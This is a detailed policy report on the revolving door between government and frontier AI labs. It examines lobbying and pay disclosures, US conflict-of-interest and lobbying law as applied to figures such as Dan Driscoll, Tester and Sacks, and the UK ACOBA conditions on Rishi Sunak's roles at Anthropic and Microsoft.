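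Lobbying totals are also a poor measure of what companies pay former officials. They exclude fees paid to advisers who do nothing that counts as lobbying. They exclude election spending, such as the money behind Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI executives helped set up to support pro-AI candidates from both parties. Trade associations report their lobbying separately. One of them, the Data Center Coalition, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier.

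The filings also don't show whether a company wanted stricter or looser rules, because a lobbying report names the bill or topic but need not state the company's position on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The watchdog notes that companies differ and that some favour more oversight. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it in October 2026, which would be reason enough for any lab to hire more lobbyists, whether it supported or opposed them.

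### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic had to disclose far more about pay in the registration statement it made public on 26 October 2026. Such statements must cover the pay of executive officers as well as directors, according to *Executive Compensation*, part of the law firm Cooley's guide to drafting them. Companies must also explain how they set executive pay unless they qualify as small or "emerging growth" businesses. Anthropic claimed neither status, so the fuller rules apply to it.

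Disclosure is very detailed for the people at the top. Dina (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, citing the filing, that Amodei, the chief executive, received $17,958,298 in 2025, mostly in shares and options. His salary was $654,167, and the company spent more than four times as much on his personal security. The filing also lists $97,055 for his personal travel by private jet.

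The pay tables leave out five of Anthropic's seven co-founders because the company does not count them as executive officers, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). The five hold titles such as chief compute officer and chief science officer, and each had a stake worth at least $21 billion at the valuations reported before the sale. Gerut had to infer their recent awards from the numbers of shares and options they held. A former official with a similar title, such as chief global affairs officer, could be left out for the same reason.

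Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board after the 2025 financial year, the last one completed and the one covered by the main table of directors' pay. A company may also describe more recent pay, as Anthropic did with the raises it gave Dario and Daniela Amodei in July 2026. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to report its directors' pay for 2026 in its next annual disclosures.

The pay rules do not require Anthropic to name the members of its advisory council or disclose their fees, because they are neither directors nor executive officers. The table of directors' pay also need not cover the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although they can elect most of the board. Securities law exists to protect investors, and a fee that would matter a great deal to a retired senator makes no difference to the value of a company that hoped to be worth at least $1.5 trillion. For oversight,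 the important question is how large the fee is for the person who receives it, which no stock-market rule addresses.

### Meetings with British ministers

British government departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) used official data to identify every AI-related meeting since 2012 with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. The number rose from 42 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. The UK meetings were concentrated in the Treasury and the departments for science, business and culture.

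An increase this large shows that ministers now discuss AI with outsiders much more often, but it is weaker evidence that the labs have gained influence. The count starts in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. By 2025, banks and universities also had reason to raise AI with ministers, and the total covers every kind of organisation, not just frontier labs. The group calls all these contacts lobbying, although ministers may have initiated some of the meetings.

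Of 103 AI-related meetings reported in Scotland since 2022, 63% promoted greater use of AI or building infrastructure for it, only 9% dealt with its risks, and the rest were neutral. Spotlight on Corruption, another campaign group, found a similar imbalance in lobbying of the UK government on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses made up 79% of the organisations involved, and ministers had recorded meetings with only two community groups and no environmental organisations. These figures suggest a risk of one-sided advice, whether or not companies employ people who used to be in government.

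The published lists come out late. When Transparency International UK published its analysis in mid-November 2026, the UK data stopped in late June. The lists also usually name the organisation but not the people it sent, so a reader may not learn whether a former minister attended. American lobbying filings name the lobbyist but not the official. As a result, the public cannot routinely see in either country that a particular former official met a particular serving one.

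Britain's statutory register of lobbyists does little to fill the gap. It covers only people who lobby for paying clients, not a company's own staff, so George Osborne would not have to register to speak to a minister for OpenAI, his employer. Transparency International UK found that, across all industries, at most 4% of the organisations in the departments' published data were on the register. The departments' lists still show the other organisations' meetings, but the register adds very little to those lists.

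Many contacts are not recorded anywhere. UK ministers do not have to report lobbying that reaches them by WhatsApp, email or an impromptu phone call. Special advisers, the political aides whom ministers appoint, do not have to declare any dealings with lobbyists. In May 2026 the Guardian reported that the prime minister's main business aide had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large US technology companies. None of those meetings is among the almost 500, and the aide broke no disclosure rule by leaving them out. The gap matters more for companies that employ former ministers, who are likely to know the aides and have their phone numbers.

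Scotland's lobbying law is stricter on paper but has gaps. Lobbyists must declare a video call with a minister, but not if the camera is off. They don't have to declare meetings with senior civil servants, and they report only every six months, by which time the government may have made the decision they were trying to influence.

### Freedom of information requests

A freedom of information request is the only one of these methods that can produce the messages themselves. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the American data company Palantir had used WhatsApp to lobby Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, about applying its software to family doctors' records. According to Transparency International UK, the exchange became public only because a campaign group had requested it.

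Such requests work best for people who already suspect something. The person asking has to guess the right official, months and subject, and the official has to have kept the messages. The laws also let public bodies withhold commercial secrets and some internal policy advice, both of which are common in dealings between a government and an AI lab. In the United States the law does not apply to Congress or to the president's closest staff. Neither country's law applies to the companies, so a contract between a lab and its adviser stays private unless a copy ends up in a government file.

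### The Revolving Door Project's tracker

Official records are patchy, so the best-known count of officials who moved to AI companies comes from a campaign group, the Revolving Door Project. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 people as of 3 August 2026. The group's researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Joe Biden and were now employees or directors of AI companies. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, then checked each career against professional biographies and government records.

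Nine days later the Revolving Door Project put the total at over 100. Such a quick rise probably came more from continued searching than from new hiring. OpenAI had 22 of the people, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine. These three frontier labs account for fewer than half of the total because the tracker also includes chipmakers, defense companies, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and firms that invest in AI start-ups.

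The tracker is still useful because it collects names that no government record would have brought together. It has shown, for instance, that Anthropic hired three former National Security Council staff, Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, and that Sasha Baker, who served at both the council and the Defense Department, works on national security policy at OpenAI.

The tracker cannot show how unusual the AI industry is. An American administration fills about 4,000 political posts, so a hundred people would equal 2 or 3% of that number, and the list also includes some career officials. Law firms, banks and defense contractors may have hired more of Biden's staff or fewer. There is no matching count for Trump's officials, or for the Obama officials who went to technology companies a decade earlier. Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret, because the tracker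 does not adjust for company size or for how many former officials applied. Meta's nine look small, for example, because it employs far more people than OpenAI.

The Revolving Door Project's political aims also affect how it describes the people on its list. It assumes that former officials who join AI companies are helping them "shore up their political power". However, one of the people it counts at Meta manages a child safety project, which may have little to do with political power. Each job has to be examined separately to determine whether it raises a concern for oversight.

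The tracker's most serious limit for studying advisory roles is that it covers only employees and directors. On a strict reading of the method, Jill Hruby, the Biden appointee on Anthropic's advisory council, does not qualify, since council members are neither. The tracker also excludes former members of Congress, such as Jon Tester, because they did not work in the executive branch. Outside advisers are also harder to find by searching professional biographies, since a person with several part-time clients may not list them all. The total is therefore likely to be too low as a count of paid advisers, though it is also likely to be too high for frontier labs alone.

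## The American rules

American law restricts what officials may work on while they look for a job at an AI company and whom in government they may contact once they have it, but it rarely stops them from taking the job. Most of the rules are in one chapter of federal criminal law, the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). The federal Office of Government Ethics writes regulations that explain the chapter, and ethics lawyers in each department apply it to individual officials.

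### Job talks while still in office

Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a chapter for law students, describes federal ethics law as trying to regulate the pull of private employment because the law cannot prohibit that pull. Section 208 bars officials from working on a matter that affects a company's finances if they are negotiating with the company over a job or have agreed to take one. The ethics office's regulations apply even before negotiations start, treating an official as seeking a job once she sends a company her CV or answers its approach with anything other than a refusal.

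Suppose a Commerce Department official is deciding on an export licence for a lab's newest model when the lab's policy chief asks whether she would consider a job there. She can keep working on the licence if she says she isn't interested, but she has to leave it to a colleague if she tells him to ask again in the spring.

Section 208 also covers rules that focus on a small, identifiable group of companies, so an official discussing a job with a frontier lab would probably have to stand aside from a testing requirement written only for such labs. It does not cover a strategy for the whole economy, so an official drafting a broad AI plan could discuss a job with a lab and keep drafting, though a cautious ethics lawyer might tell him to stop.

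Under the STOCK Act of 2012, officials senior enough to file public financial reports must tell their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate a job, and must name the company. Agencies don't normally publish these notices. If Dan Driscoll began negotiating with OpenAI while he was Army secretary, the Army's ethics lawyers should have a dated record of it.

People who buy things for the government face tighter limits. An official who works on a large purchase must report a bidder's approach about a job even if she turns it down. Someone who held one of several key posts on a contract worth more than $10 million, such as program manager, may not take pay from the contractor for a year. This one-year rule is the closest American law comes to banning the job itself, and it affects contracting staff much more often than cabinet secretaries.

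### Contacts after leaving

Section 207 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. § 207) restricts what officials may do after they leave government. Nearly all its bans forbid contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence it.

A former executive branch official may never contact the federal government on someone else's behalf to try to influence a contract, investigation, licence application or similar matter in which he took a substantial personal part. For two years after leaving, he also may not do so on matters that were pending under his authority in his last year of service, even if he did not work on them, provided he knows or should know they were pending under him. Both bans apply only if the matter involved specific parties when he took part in it or was responsible for it.

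Senior officials also face a cooling-off period. For one year they may not ask their former department for official action on any subject, even one they never worked on. For cabinet members and the most senior White House staff, the ban lasts two years and also covers requests to top political appointees across the executive branch.

The requirement of specific parties restricts officials who test a single AI model more than those who write the policy on testing. A test of one company's model would probably meet the requirement, so a CAISI employee who tested an OpenAI model could never argue with the government about that test on OpenAI's behalf. An official who wrote the government's whole policy on testing could contact officials about it as soon as any cooling-off period ended. The law treats them differently because it mainly aims to stop people from switching sides in a dispute, and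 a policy has no sides in that sense. But a policy has a wider effect than a test of one model, because it affects every lab for years.

Whether the one-year cooling-off period applies depends mostly on pay. For officials outside the special pay scale for top posts, it applies to those who earned at least 86.5% of the scale's second-highest rate, or about $195,000 a year in 2025. Whether it applied to Dean Ball, Thomas Lind or Sihao Huang depends on their salaries in government. Anyone it covered could not seek official action from anyone in the Executive Office of the President, because the law does not let the ethics office treat the Executive Office's units as separate agencies. Ball joined OpenAI almost a year after he left government, so the ban would have had only weeks left if it applied to him.

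Several exceptions matter for a technical industry. Former executive branch officials may contact the government to provide scientific or technological information, if that is their only purpose and they follow procedures the agency accepts. A former CAISI tester now at a lab could use this exception to explain to old colleagues how a model behaves, but not to argue that it is safe enough to release, though the two are hard to separate in practice. Former officials may also testify under oath, and they can make unpaid statements based on special knowledge without breaching a cooling-off period.

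### When an adviser must register as a lobbyist

Former officials may lobby if the bans have expired or never applied to them. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 determines whether this lobbying must be publicly disclosed.

A person counts as a lobbyist for a client or employer only if they are paid, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Preparation counts toward the 20%. The organisation must also meet a financial threshold, which since January 2025 has been $16,000 a quarter in spending for a company with its own lobbyists and $3,500 in income from the client for an outside firm. Frontier labs easily pass the company threshold, so whether their advisers count as lobbyists depends on the advisers' contacts and time.

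An adviser who works 80 hours a quarter for a lab does not have to register as a lobbyist if she spends less than 20 percent of that time, or 16 hours, on lobbying. If she meets two senators for an hour each and spends eight hours preparing, she has lobbied for ten hours and does not have to register. A full-time employee who works 500 hours a quarter could lobby for 99 of them without registering. An adviser who never contacts an official does not have to register, however many hours she spends on the lab's lobbying strategy.

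The law also excludes many communications with officials from its definition of lobbying contacts, including speeches, requests for a meeting, comments filed in a public proceeding and written answers to an official's request for specific information. An official can therefore ask a former colleague for their view, and the written answer will not count as a lobbying contact.

### Why behind-the-scenes help is mostly legal

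The ethics office's regulation on section 207, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, does not forbid a former employee to help someone else, as long as the help involves no communication with the government or appearance before it. The regulation defines both terms broadly. A former official who sits silently in a meeting with government staff has made an appearance, and a short phone call to an old colleague about a pending case is a communication.

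But a former official at a lab can do a great deal without either. If the Commerce Department threatens to restrict the lab's exports, she can explain how the department makes such decisions, draft the lab's letter for a colleague to sign and coach the people who will meet with officials. She must not intend officials to know that the letter's arguments are hers. She is also still bound by the laws on classified information and trade secrets, so she can use what she learned about how officials think but not another company's confidential test results.

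The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 would have barred some former senior officials from helping others prepare representations to the government, but Congress narrowed the provision in 1979, before it took effect, after warnings that officials would resign to avoid it. Restricting only contacts with the government also has practical advantages. Someone in government witnesses each contact, and there is often a record of it, while advice stays inside the company. A ban on advice would also be hard to distinguish from a ban on taking the job, because a former official cannot separate what she knows about government from her general experience.

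Advice itself is illegal in a few cases. *Hiring From the Federal Government*, a law firm's guide for employers, warns that behind-the-scenes help can break the rules on foreign entities and on trade and treaty negotiations. Former government lawyers must also follow their profession's rules, which in Washington forbid them to take on work connected with a matter they had a substantial role in while in government, even if they never contact an official about it.

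### Section 1045 and the Pentagon

Another law, section 1045 of the 2018 defense authorization act, restricts lobbying by former generals, admirals and senior Pentagon civilians. The Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020) explains how the Pentagon applies it. The restriction lasts one year for one- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents, and two years for three- and four-star officers and all Senate-confirmed presidential appointees. For Paul Nakasone, a four-star general who retired in February 2024, it would have ended around February 2026.

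The law bars a former official from making lobbying contacts with political appointees, generals or admirals inside the Pentagon, but lets him help colleagues prepare to do so. It bars both the contact and the preparation when the lobbying is outside the Pentagon and the Pentagon is a party to the matter. A retired general could therefore coach a lab's staff for a meeting with the Army about a contract, but not for a meeting with the White House about the same contract. In *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities* (2018), the law firm Wiley read the ban more strictly, as covering behind-the-scenes work in connection with direct contacts generally. The Pentagon's own ethics lawyers use the department's later, narrower reading.

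Section 1045 allows a good deal of ordinary business. A former official may take part in a bid that answers a published notice and may hold technical discussions that an existing contract requires, but may not use those discussions to seek a new contract.

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen the law. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster* reports that the proposal would abolish the one-year bans and the limits on behind-the-scenes work. The most senior officials would still be barred for two years after leaving, but only from contacting the department or agency where they had served in their last year. The Pentagon argued that the present law hurts recruitment and cuts the department off from its former officials' expertise. It had made a similar request in 2020, without success.

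Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* adds that the Pentagon considers the limits on behind-the-scenes work hard to enforce. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes the magazine, called this a "cop-out", because consulting is a familiar way around cooling-off periods. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) said the change would help companies win contracts through connections instead of the quality of their work. Private advice is hard to police, as the Pentagon says, but so is most private misconduct, and a rule can still influence people who want to obey the law and ask an ethics lawyer what it permits.

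The proposal's fate depends on the 2027 defense authorization bill. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, but the Senate voted against taking up its committee's text, according to POGO (2026). In mid-September the two chambers were about to negotiate a final bill.

### Presidential ethics pledges

Presidents have often gone beyond the statutes by requiring their appointees to sign a pledge. As POGO's *Defense lobbying ban might drain Pentagon swamp* notes, the pledge in Donald Trump's first term barred appointees from lobbying their former agency for five years. It also barred them for life from lobbying for foreign governments. Trump revoked it on his last day in office, which released the people who had signed it.

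Joe Biden's pledge of January 2021 was shorter but dealt directly with advisers. It extended the cooling-off period from one year to two. It also made departing senior officials promise that for a year they would not help others make contacts they were barred from making themselves. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and there is no public record of a replacement.

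People who joined and left Trump's second administration are therefore subject only to the statutes. Under the pledge from Trump's first term, Driscoll could not have lobbied the Army until September 2031. Under Biden's pledge, he could not have helped OpenAI approach the Pentagon, even behind the scenes, until September 2027. A new president could restore either pledge for future appointees in a day, and the next president could revoke it as quickly.

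### Dan Driscoll's limits until 2028

Driscoll left the Pentagon in September 2026. The statutes limit what he can do for OpenAI in several ways, and the exact dates when these limits end depend on his last official day. No one has suggested that he has breached any of them.

| Limit | What he may not do | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Ask anyone in the Defense Department for official action on OpenAI's behalf | September 2027 |
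| Foreign governments | Represent or advise a foreign government that wants to influence a US decision | September 2027 |
| Section 1045 | Lobby the Pentagon's political appointees, generals and admirals, or work on lobbying other agencies about a matter to which the Pentagon is a party | September 2028 |
| Matters under his authority | Contact the executive branch or courts about specific contracts or cases pending under him in his last year | September 2028 |
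| Matters he handled himself | Contact the executive branch or courts about specific contracts or cases in which he took a substantial part | Never |

An Army secretary is paid at the second-highest rate for top officials, one step below the defense secretary, so his general cooling-off period lasts one year instead of two. But it covers the whole Defense Department. The ethics office can treat the Army as a separate agency for many departing Army officials, but section 207 doesn't allow this for officials at Driscoll's level.

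His push for commercial software probably doesn't trigger the permanent ban, because it was a general policy with no specific parties. But if he had worked on a particular Army contract with OpenAI, he could never contact the government about that contract on the company's behalf.

Nitzberg (2026) mentions in *Former Trump Army secretary lands new job at tech company* that Driscoll was also acting director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. If he still held that post within a year of leaving government, the cooling-off period should also cover the bureau and possibly its parent, the Justice Department. The wider coverage would make little difference to a job focused on national security.

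The limits have large gaps. They don't stop Driscoll from lobbying Congress, so he could ask the Senate's defense committee for more spending on military AI the day after he left office. Section 1045 covers only political appointees and senior officers, so from September 2027 he could also approach the Pentagon's career civil servants, except about specific matters from his time in office. He could also discuss national AI policy with Vice President JD Vance, but not a Pentagon contract with OpenAI.

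Driscoll's focus on allies makes the rule on foreign governments relevant, one of the few that forbid advice. It covers foreign governments and political parties, and OpenAI is neither. OpenAI wants him to work with "allied institutions", which the law allows as long as he is not trying to influence an American decision.

For example, he could advise Ukraine's government on how to use Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber-defense program, but until September 2027 he could not advise it on how to persuade Washington to pay for the program. A joint request by OpenAI and Ukraine would be harder to judge, because advice meant for his employer might also help Ukraine. His best protection would be written advice from the Army's ethics lawyers, which the law firm's guide tells employers to obtain before hiring.

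His role in talks on ending the war in Ukraine could trigger another restriction. People who took part in a treaty negotiation in their last year of service may not use certain undisclosed information to advise anyone on the negotiation for a year after leaving. This applies only to agreements that need the Senate's consent, and it is unclear whether a settlement in Ukraine would need it.

### Roy Blunt and Jon Tester

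Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office. The ban covers both chambers, their staff and the smaller offices that serve them. Blunt left the Senate on 3 January 2023, so his ban ended on 3 January 2025, almost eight months before Anthropic announced its advisory council. Tester left on 3 January 2025, so his ban runs until 3 January 2027 and had a little over 16 months left when the council began.

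During that time Tester could advise Anthropic on how to approach Congress, but he could not contact members or their staff on the company's behalf. The ban does not cover the executive branch, so he could have spoken for Anthropic at the Pentagon, whose budget he used to oversee, as soon as he joined. Driscoll, by contrast, may lobby Congress but not his former department. A company with both kinds of adviser could therefore lawfully reach both branches, with each adviser speaking to the branch where he did not serve.

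The foreign-government rule also applied to Tester until January 2026. The council's work for Anthropic extends to American allies, so during the council's first four months he could not advise allied governments on how to influence American decisions.

Blunt no longer faces a waiting period. Anthropic's announcement also listed him as chairman of leadership strategies at HB Strategies, a government relations firm. If he lobbied for a client, the registration test would apply to him as it does to anyone else. Advising Anthropic as a council member does not by itself meet that test.

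### Advisers who keep their investments

Congress created the special government employee category so that the government could use scientists and executives who would not join full-time. These part-time officials may keep their private salaries, and those who served fewer than 60 days in their final year of service have no general cooling-off period. Section 208 still applies in full, so they may not work on matters that affect their own investments unless they obtain a waiver.

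For most officials, the person who appointed them may grant a waiver after finding in writing that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The ethics office's regulations allow that person to compare the investment with the official's total wealth. The comparison is a sensible guide to temptation, because a $50,000 stake matters less to a billionaire than to a civil servant, but it also means that the richest advisers can keep the largest stakes.

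David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received two waivers from the White House counsel in 2025, one for cryptocurrency in March and one for AI in June. According to the March waiver, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, of which at least $85 million was his own.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI that might benefit from his policies. Critics argued that a waiver could not remove a conflict on that scale. That September, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats had asked whether he had exceeded the limit of 130 days a year.

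Sacks dismissed the newspaper's findings as a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, and that the ethics office had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others. She also said that serving in government had cost him money.

The number of investments is a poor guide to their value or to which decisions affected them. Many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies, so a technology investor would probably have many AI holdings. But Sacks advised on policy for the whole industry, and a policy that raises the value of AI companies in general would help someone with hundreds of small stakes. The waivers made his involvement lawful under section 208. Whether the government should have granted them depends on how much conflict of interest it ought to accept in return for expertise.

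Section 208 has a different waiver test for special government employees on formal advisory committees, such as the president's science council, which Sacks joined in 2026. The appointing official must find that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is easier to pass for someone with rare knowledge, because a great enough need can outweigh even a large conflict.

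### How often the government enforces these laws

Prosecutions are rare. The ethics office's surveys of prosecutions under the conflict-of-interest laws typically list a handful of cases a year, in a federal civilian workforce of about two million. No prosecution over a job at a frontier lab is publicly known. The office cannot prosecute and refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department. A breach of section 207 or 208 can lead to up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful, and the government can also sue for a civil penalty.

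The cases that reach court tend to involve blatant misconduct. In May 2025 a jury convicted Robert Burke, a retired four-star admiral, of bribery and of breaking section 208. While in command, he steered a Navy contract to a company in return for a job with a $500,000 salary. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison. People prosecuted for contacts after leaving office usually receive lighter sentences. Doug Hampton, a former aide to Senator John Ensign, pleaded guilty in 2012 to lobbying the Senate during his one-year ban and received a year's probation.

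Lobbying law has a similar record. Officials in Congress have referred thousands of late or missing reports to federal prosecutors in Washington, who mostly ask the lobbyist to file them. Congress strengthened the law in 2007, but no one was charged with a crime under the stronger version until 2020, when prosecutors charged Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist who had already been to prison for corruption.

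Few prosecutions could mean either that most people comply or that nobody notices breaches, and the number of cases does not show which. Former officials have strong reasons to comply, because ethics lawyers brief them before they leave and a conviction would end the career that made them attractive to a company. But a phone call between old colleagues leaves little evidence, the official who takes the call has no reason to report it, and prosecutors must prove an intent to influence.

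Section 1045 has no penalty. The Pentagon's instruction sends allegations to the department's inspectors general and lets officials decide whether a breach should affect someone's employment or a purchase. A purchasing rule has put some pressure on companies since 2022. *Representation Relating to Compensation of Former DOD Officials* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, has each bidder for a defense contract state that, to the best of its knowledge, the former Pentagon officials who will work for it on the contract comply with section 207 and section 1045. A company that knowingly made a false statement could itself face legal trouble.

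Outsiders cannot easily check such statements. The Pentagon keeps a database of the ethics advice it gives to departing officials who plan to work for contractors, and POGO has tried without success to have it published. The purchasing rule also does not cover some AI deals. The Pentagon signed its 2025 agreement with Anthropic as a prototype project, under an authority that Congress created to attract companies unused to defense work. Such agreements are generally exempt from the ordinary purchasing regulations.

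## The British rules and the Sunak appointments

American law mostly lets former officials take a job at an AI company and then limits whom they may contact, whereas British former ministers must seek advice before they take the job. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* (2025) requires them to do this for every appointment for two years after leaving office, and to follow the advice. Similar rules cover civil servants and special advisers. The duty on ministers comes from the Ministerial Code, which the prime minister issues, and not from an act of Parliament, so breaking it is not a crime.

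The rules assume that the public benefits when former ministers can move into business. The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that each case is considered individually. The worry is that a company offered the job because of the minister's past decisions, or could misuse what the minister knows.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave this advice until it closed on 13 October 2025. Six of its members considered Rishi Sunak's application to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. According to *Sunak, Rishi*, ACOBA's list of his cases, the committee sent him its letter in September 2025. It published the letter on 9 October. The letter covers the facts of the role, the government's assessment and the reasons for each restriction, which is more than the public knows about any of the American roles.

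### How ACOBA judged the Anthropic job

ACOBA first considered whether the job was a reward. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic notes that Sunak was the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and that he announced the institute that now tests frontier models for the British government. But the Cabinet Office, which assessed his application, knew of no decision he had made specific to Anthropic. He had met the company once, at a roundtable in May 2023 that included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and may have come across it at large events. The government's agreements with Anthropic date from 2025, after he left office. Sunak told the committee that the company contacted him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

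This test works better for a minister who awarded a contract than for a prime minister. Prime ministers rarely make decisions about a single AI company, but their decisions about the whole industry can be worth more to that company than any contract. Sunak's government, for example, left the testing of models voluntary, which suited every lab. ACOBA accepted that some of his policies could look beneficial to Anthropic. It treated this as a reason to restrict the role, but not as evidence that the role was a reward. That seems fair, because the same policies helped Anthropic's competitors and he had no known tie to the company when he made them.

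ACOBA was less sure about inside information. A former prime minister has seen sensitive material on nearly everything the government does. But by September 2025, Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, another party was in power and AI had advanced. He pointed to policies announced since he left, such as the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. ACOBA still thought it hard to show that everything he knew was out of date, and it gave weight to his assurance that he would not advise on particular UK policies.

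ACOBA was most worried about access. Anthropic has a large interest in British policy, and the committee thought people could reasonably fear that the appointment would give it unfair influence, especially while governments were arguing over how to regulate AI. Sunak said he would have no contact with the UK government and likened the role to an "internal think tank". The committee still decided that if he initiated any contact on Anthropic's behalf, nothing could remove the appearance of lobbying.

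### The five conditions and Anthropic's promises

ACOBA attached five conditions to the job:

1. Sunak may not disclose or use privileged information from his time in office.
2. He may not lobby the UK government or its agencies for Anthropic, or use his contacts there to influence policy, win business or otherwise give the company an unfair advantage.
3. He may not advise Anthropic on the terms or subject matter of any bid or contract that is with the UK government or its agencies, or that relates directly to their work.
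4. He may advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this does not conflict with his time as prime minister. The limit can cover policies that are already public if he helped to shape them.
5. He may not initiate any engagement with the UK government on the company's behalf.

The first has no end date. The other four last two years from his final day in ministerial office.

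The third and fourth conditions restrict behind-the-scenes help, which American law mostly does not. Former senator Jon Tester may advise Anthropic on how to approach Congress, but Sunak could not have given equivalent advice about a British government contract. He could probably discuss how US-China rivalry might affect chip supply, but advising on the future powers of the testing institute he founded would have been much riskier.

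The conditions have gaps. The fifth bars Sunak from initiating contact but does not stop a minister from calling him. None covers foreign governments, although a former prime minister may know more people in power abroad than at home once his party has lost an election. Foreign governments fell outside ACOBA's remit, which was to protect the integrity of the British government.

Anthropic accepted the restrictions in writing. It promised to keep Sunak's role to internal strategy, separate from any lobbying of the UK government, and to limit his advice to the permitted subjects. Other senior staff would deal with the government, and Sunak would play no part in initiating contact. The company also said it had set up internal procedures to ensure compliance. ACOBA did not describe those procedures or arrange for anyone to check them, and it had no power to punish a breach. In practice, the arrangement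 depended on the good faith of Sunak and the company, and on the embarrassment they would face if a breach became public.

Anthropic described the job publicly in similarly general terms, telling the news agency AFP that Sunak's experience would provide "valuable strategic perspective" (Free Malaysia Today, *UK’s ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic*, 2025).

### How long the conditions lasted

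The four temporary conditions ended on 5 July 2026, two years after Sunak left office. The register of MPs' interests lists his job as starting on 9 October 2025, so the conditions covered just under nine months of it. His pay agreement ran for a year from 26 September 2025. For the last 12 weeks of that agreement, only the ban on privileged information still applied under the Business Appointment Rules.

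The period was short because the two years run from the day a minister leaves office, not the day the job begins. A minister who joins a lab after 23 months faces one month of restrictions. Counting from departure makes sense for information, which goes out of date whether or not the former minister has a job, but less sense for reputation and friendships. Sunak's contacts among ministers may have mattered less than those of most former ministers, because Labour has governed since he left and has changed its leader. By August 2026 Andy Burnham's team was making appointments at Number 10, as Civil Service World's *No.10 appoints ‘expert adviser on structure and process’* (2026) shows. But some of the senior civil servants who worked for Sunak stayed after he left.

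Since the conditions ended, Sunak's declared earnings have come partly from older commitments. OpenRealm's *Rishi Sunak*, a copy of his register entries, lists two payments in August and September 2026 from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, where he is a visiting fellow. It also lists two speaking fees received on 2 October, totalling about £305,000. There is no public sign that he has approached ministers on Anthropic's behalf, but few records could show it yet because departments publish their lists of ministers' meetings months afterwards.

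### The same restrictions at Microsoft

Sunak's role at Microsoft looks riskier on paper than his role at Anthropic. Microsoft is one of the government's main suppliers, while Anthropic's 2025 memorandum with the government was non-binding. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft values its latest purchasing agreement with the government at £1.4 billion a year in one place and about £9 billion over five years in another. The two figures don't quite match, but at either value, even a small advantage in a negotiation would be worth a lot of money.

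Sunak had also dealt with Microsoft more in office. In November 2023 he announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain. He met OpenAI, in which Microsoft was the largest investor, both one-to-one and at roundtables. But his government also passed a competition law in 2024 that could hurt Microsoft's cloud business, which was unlikely to help him get a job there. ACOBA again found no decision that he could reasonably appear to have made in the hope of getting the role.

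ACOBA was concerned about access partly because of the government contracts and Microsoft's interest in policy. The committee thought the debate over AI regulation and the lobbying by large technology companies heightened the risk, as they had with Anthropic.

The conditions in the two letters were almost word for word the same. Both times, the Cabinet Office had also recommended barring Sunak from advising clients or investors with whom he had material dealings as prime minister, but ACOBA did not make this a separate condition. The similarity suggests that the committee gave more weight to the office he had held than to the company he was joining. ACOBA could have set tighter conditions for Microsoft, but it had little left to forbid short of the job itself, since Sunak had already agreed to stay away from the government and from British policy.

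### What Parliament's rules add

Sunak is still an MP, and ACOBA reminded him that the House of Commons has a separate ban on paid lobbying. MPs may not approach ministers, officials or other MPs to seek a financial or material benefit for anyone who pays them, or work as paid parliamentary consultants. These rules did not lapse in July 2026, so Sunak cannot start lobbying for a company that pays him while he remains an MP. The rules focus on benefits to the paying company, so they cover a contract for one AI developer more clearly than a policy that helps every developer a little.

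Parliament also makes MPs declare what they earn and roughly how long they work for it, so the public knows far more about Sunak's pay than about any other frontier lab adviser's. The official entries for Anthropic (UK Parliament, 2026) and Microsoft (UK Parliament, 2026) give the value, form and hours of each job. TheyWorkForYou's *Rishi Sunak* (2026), a copy of the register as of June, also lists his work for Goldman Sachs and his speeches.

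| Work | Declared value | Estimated hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one year from 26 September 2025 | £373,000, in shares | 70 | About £5,300 |
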